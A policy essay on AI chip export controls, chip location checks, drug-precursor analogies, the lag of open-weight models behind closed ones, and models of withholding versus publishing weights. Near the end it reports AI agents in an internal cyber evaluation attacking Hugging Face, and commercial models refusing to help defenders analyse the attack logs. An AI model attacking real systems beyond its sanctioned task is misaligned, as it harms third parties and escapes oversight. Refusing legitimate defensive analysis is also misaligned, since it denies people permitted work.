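Some chips get past the controls. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that B300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, were recently found in a data centre used by China Telecom. Public cases don't show how many chips reach Chinese companies illegally, because they include only the shipments that were discovered.

Enforcement of chip controls can be slow. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer that faces allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. According to The New York Times, Commerce Department agents investigated the company for months for suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department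 says it followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, roughly a year later, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List.

Government licences could matter more than smuggling. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which have the same processing score as H100s, to approved Chinese customers. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case approval of certain chips for China. Lau and colleagues report, from records that a House committee chairman released, that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

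None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But if all 880,000 were H200s, they would provide more than 1,100 times the computing power that the November rule lets a data centre provide without a licence. Searching for a few hundred smuggled chips while approving hundreds of thousands makes little sense unless officials are confident about what the approved buyers will do with them. Congress may settle the matter. In late November lawmakers were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese companies remote access to them.

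### Checking where a chip is

A seller can visit a data centre to find out whether the chips arrived, but the owner may move them the next day. Location checks are meant to reveal such a move without another visit.

One way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the number being sent, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could use this to confirm that a chip isn't in mainland China. Smugglers can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so they would have to extract the key from the chip or leave another working chip behind to reply in its place. Giving every chip a different key prevents that substitution.

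A chip that is switched off or disconnected won't reply at all. The missing reply, like a broken seal, gives officials a reason to visit.

Hardware measures are at very different stages.

| Measure | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for shipments of advanced chips | In force |
| Checks on who rents computing from foreign data centres | In force since 19 November, with 90 days for existing services to get a licence |
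| Chips that sign statements about their software | Available on some commercial chips |
| Location checks | Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud providers must do them |
| A legal duty to check chips' locations | Proposed in Congress in the Chip Security Act |
| An international register of chips | Proposed by researchers |
| Limits on how many chips can work together | Proposed by researchers |
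| Chips that need outside permission to run large jobs | Proposed by researchers |

Of these location checks, Nvidia's requirement is the closest to wide use, but the company announced it only in late November, while preparing for hearings in Congress. Nvidia has also told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. Because Nvidia profits from selling more chips, its checks will be more convincing if someone independent can see the results.

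The proposals at the bottom of the table would do more than find missing chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a chip could block a large training run from starting until several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had signed their approval. They compare this with the locks on American nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorised person to open. Such a mechanism would let governments control what people do with a chip as well as who owns it. But it would work only on chips that manufacturers had built or modified for it, and millions of others would remain in use.

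Such a lock could itself be dangerous. A hacker who learned how to operate it might shut down data centres in many countries, and officials with a veto over training runs could use the veto to protect favoured companies or punish critics. Sastry and colleagues present these measures as ideas for further research, and disagree with one another about which would be desirable.

Location checks are much less intrusive, but they only show where a chip is. A chip in Johor can pass every check while a customer in Shenzhen uses it remotely, so the data centre still has to find out who the customer is.

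## Estimating how long a control holds and whom it delays

A company that can't buy advanced chips may rent them, smuggle them or wait for a domestic manufacturer to catch up, so chip controls mainly gain time. Many controls on physical goods do the same, including some of the most successful. To decide whether a control is worth imposing, a government has to estimate how long it will last and whom it will delay.

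### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

In May 1995 the US Drug Enforcement Administration shut down two companies that apparently supplied more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. A recent law had made the shutdown easier by letting officials revoke a chemical distributor's registration without proving criminal intent. Supply fell so suddenly that researchers could compare the drug market just before and after.

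Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their earlier levels within eighteen months.

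A systematic review by Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, notes that hospital admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change. A general shift in drug use or record-keeping is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The closures seem to have prevented a good deal of harm for about a year and a half, until producers found other chemicals or suppliers.

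The review covers 26 studies of 37 interventions and counts 14 of the interventions as effective. There were probably fewer separate successes, because the review credits the 1995 closures and a law it dates to the same year with each roughly halving methamphetamine-related hospital admissions in California, and much of the two reported falls must overlap.

The effects lasted from a few months to at least seven years. Methamphetamine producers recovered quickly because they could switch ingredients or move, while cocaine and heroin producers had fewer options. The longest effect followed a 2006 US restriction on a chemical used to make cocaine, after which past-year cocaine use in the United States fell by 32%. Giommoni and colleagues want that result confirmed elsewhere before relying on it. Other countries also get their cocaine from South America, so they should have had a shortage too.

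Many of the failures came from restricting a source that large producers didn't use. Between 2004 and 2006, US states limited pharmacy sales of cold medicines that small laboratories turned into methamphetamine. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimated that these laws cut the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. According to the review, the same research found no change in the drug's price or consumption. Freylejer and Orr, in another study in the review, found that the laws roughly doubled or tripled domestic producers' costs, but imports from Mexico cancelled 62–83% of the price rise that would otherwise have followed. The number of closed laboratories was therefore a poor measure of the laws' effect on drug use.

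### How far open-weight models lag

For a restricted AI model, the equivalent of the Mexican imports is a substitute, meaning another way to get an adequate version of the same capability. Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to study because anyone can test them and their release dates are public.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days later and scored 159.4. Kimi K2.6 was closer to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old and had scored 153.5. The scores are uncertain, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs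 from 148 to 159.

For many proposed controls, hacking ability matters more than a general score. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The institute had estimated a lag of six to ten months in tests run between January and September 2025. It relied mainly on 70 narrow tasks, with weaker evidence from a few cyber ranges, practice networks where a model must carry out a longer attack.

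More recently, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reported on 16 October 2026 that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch's index of cyber abilities as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model on the index.

| Source | What it compares | Lag | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months | October 2025 |
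| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months | May 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4–7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the tests differ. They may also be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML test, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's general index has the same bias, the true gap is nearly eight months rather than four. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because testers often run open-weight models through outside companies to keep their questions private, and those companies sometimes run the models badly.

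Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to expressing the gap as a single number because that hides which capabilities the tests cover. An official who wants to delay one capability, such as writing exploits, should therefore look for a measurement of that capability.

The lag may also understate the time a control would gain. Rivals have been able to distil the closed models on sale, so a model kept entirely private might stay ahead for longer. A published model may also be out of reach for people without the hardware to run it. Moonshot released the weights of its much larger Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, which an intelligence service can get much more easily than a small hospital can.

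### Who waits longest

Commey builds his model of withholding around differences in how easily users can find substitutes. A developer that withholds an AI model delays only people who cannot get a comparable one elsewhere. Well-funded adversaries may be able to steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through a reseller, build their own or use a foreign release. A town's water company or a volunteer who maintains widely used software can do few of these things, some of which are illegal. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding the model may delay the defenders more.

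The model assumes that a group without a substitute always has the same chance of finding one in the next week, however long it has already waited. If λ is the group's rate per year, then:

Chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e^(−λt)

The constant e is about 2.718, and the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey sets the baseline rate λ at 0.95 for capable adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, there is a 61% chance that adversaries have a substitute and a 50% chance that defenders do. Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data.

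If the developer published the weights immediately, everyone able to run the model would have it. After one year, publication would have raised the adversaries' chance of having the model by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. On these numbers, withholding the weights delays the adversaries but delays the defenders more.

This comparison treats the model as equally useful to both groups. In his baseline, Commey actually makes it somewhat more useful to adversaries, at 1.10 units against 0.95. Multiplying each group's usefulness by its chance of still being without a substitute gives the capability that publication adds:

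Added capability at time t = usefulness × e^(−λt)

After a year this comes to about 0.43 units for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so the difference has almost gone. Adversaries gain more during roughly the first seven months after publication. An official who mainly fears an attack in the next few months could therefore reach a different conclusion from one who is planning for next year, even if both accept every number in the model.

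Defenders may also be the faster group. Commey gives an example in which adversaries have a rate of 0.2 and defenders 1.5. Publication would then add about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders after one year. The example might describe a specialised model that large security companies could soon copy but a small criminal gang could not.

### A head start for defenders

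A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and publish it later. Access alone protects nobody. The defenders have to find the flaws in their software, write corrections and install them, and they have to finish before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the public release. If μ is the rate at which defenders complete this work and τ is the length of the head start in years, then:

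Chance that defenders finish in time = μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders would beat the adversaries if the race had no time limit. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the public release.

If defenders need three months on average (μ = 4), adversaries need four (λ = 3), and the head start is three months (τ = 0.25), the chance that defenders are ready first is 4/7 × (1 − e^(−1.75)), or about 47%. Adversaries are ready first in about 35% of cases, and the public release comes before either side is ready in the remaining 17% or so. The four-month figure is Epoch's general lag, used as a rough guess at the adversaries' wait.

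These inputs are only illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

| Defenders' average time | Adversaries' average wait | Head start | Chance of protection in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 3 months | 47% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 6 months | 55% |
| 3 months | 4 months | Unlimited | 57% |
| 3 months | 7 months | 3 months | 53% |
| 6 weeks | 4 months | 3 months | 68% |

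Doubling the head start adds eight percentage points here, whereas halving the defenders' working time adds 21. A government might therefore help such a scheme more by paying for engineers who can install corrections quickly than by arguing for a longer delay. Commey similarly recommends tying the public release to milestones, such as tested corrections and protected systems, rather than to a date.

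The formula describes one typical defender. Even if the selected companies finish in time, customers of all the other companies remain exposed. The formula also assumes that nothing leaks while the defenders work, which is doubtful for software because a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. On 29 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users had not yet received them. A defender who publishes a fix before users can install it may therefore reveal the flaw to an attacker with a much weaker model.

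### What could reverse the result

The rates do not account for people who would never steal or distil a model but would misuse one they could download. Commey calls them opportunistic adversaries. Their chance of finding a substitute under a restriction is close to zero, so publication gives them nearly the whole capability. If there are many of them and they can do serious harm, withholding the model may be right even when capable adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Published weights also cannot be recalled, which can be a deciding reason to withhold them.

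To combine these effects, Commey compares hosted access, a head start for defenders, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost no safeguards. He adds up the benefits and harms of each, giving later ones less weight. At his baseline values, the head start scores slightly higher than open weights with safeguards, and hosted access scores well below both. The best head start lasts 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum he allowed, and he cautions against treating that length as a recommendation.

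He then ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of inputs. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and open weights with few safeguards in 6.8%. Hosted access was best in 2.5% of combinations when casual misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when casual misuse was in the highest quarter.

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. When he widened the ranges, hosted access came out best in 32.3% of the combinations, almost as many as open weights with safeguards. He also fixed the order of benefits among the three options that end with the weights being published, and varied only the size of those benefits. Someone who doubts that open models bring large benefits will therefore find the results tilted towards publication.

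The assumption that the two groups wait independently is hard to defend. When Zhipu published GLM-5.3, adversaries and defenders got a substitute on the same day. A more realistic estimate would have both waits end together fairly often. The groups would then differ in how soon each can use the substitute, which can depend on law as much as on skill. In November 2026, two House committees proposed a ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure. There may be security reasons for the ban, but it would stop some American defenders from using GLM-5.3 and would not bind a foreign intelligence service.

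Commey also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but a weaker model might find flaws nearly as well as the restricted one and still fail at a long attack on a network. An official would need to estimate the delay separately for each task.

The model is most useful for identifying what to measure. Nobody has measured how long capable adversaries take to obtain an adequate substitute by any route, how long a hospital takes to install protections once it has access, or how many attackers would act only if they could download an AI model freely. Until someone does, claims that withholding an AI model gains a year, or gains nothing, are largely guesses.

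### Restrict, prepare or publish

People who agree that controls mostly gain time still disagree about how to use that time. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 for restricting the spread of dangerous AI much as governments restrict fissile material. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argued the same year for treating restriction as a way to gain time to prepare. Others want developers to publish models so that as many defenders as possible can use them.

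The restrictive position is strongest when only a few organisations have a dangerous capability and no adequate substitute exists. Each month of delay then keeps the capability from nearly everyone who would misuse it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose permanent restrictions. Anyone could download models with deliberately limited abilities for learning, researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, and only vetted organisations could use the most advanced, but they would not receive the weights. An independent body would assign each model to a tier based on whichever of these factors was most worrying: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people would use it, or its purpose and safety record.

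Besides the problem of recall, they point out that testing an original model reveals little about the altered versions people make from it. That seems right, and the scheme leaves harmless models open. But the scheme works only if the other leading developers follow it. Toh and Jain suggest an international standards body modelled on the IETF, which writes technical standards for the internet. Companies mostly follow those standards because they want their equipment to work together. A company that hopes to win customers by publishing its weights has no similar reason to accept an access tier.

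Those who favour preparation expect substitutes to arrive anyway. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) combine limits on release with public investment in readiness. They want developers to publish weights only with credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and they reject the argument that publication is safe because no catastrophe has happened so far. They also point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, which makes it risky to rely on restriction alone.

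A government can announce preparations without protecting anything. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and to companies that run critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the White House said the clearinghouse had begun receiving and ranking reports but gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Without such figures, nobody can tell whether the time gained by a restriction has improved protection.

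Supporters of open release argue that defenders are many and varied. Volunteers and small companies know their own software in ways that a few selected partners can't, so wider access may lead to repairs that nobody else would make. This helps only if those people install the repairs. In 2024 a US government agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as they improved, as Toh and Jain report. Models have become far more capable since then, so the finding that restrictions were not justified should be reconsidered.

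The best evidence for the openness argument comes from a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, by OpenAI's AI agents, which had been running in an internal cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards. To analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial services, but those models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands and exploits. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, which also kept the evidence away from other companies.

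In that case, safeguards obstructed the defenders while they were working out what the attackers had done, and an open-weight model let them finish. But this is one incident, described mainly by a company whose business is sharing open models, and nobody has measured how often providers refuse such work or how quickly they could lift a refusal. The incident also doesn't show that the weights had to be public. Commey suggests that emergency responders could keep an approved, unpublished model on their own systems, or that providers could give identified responders a monitored emergency mode. Both options require a list of vetted responders drawn up before an attack.
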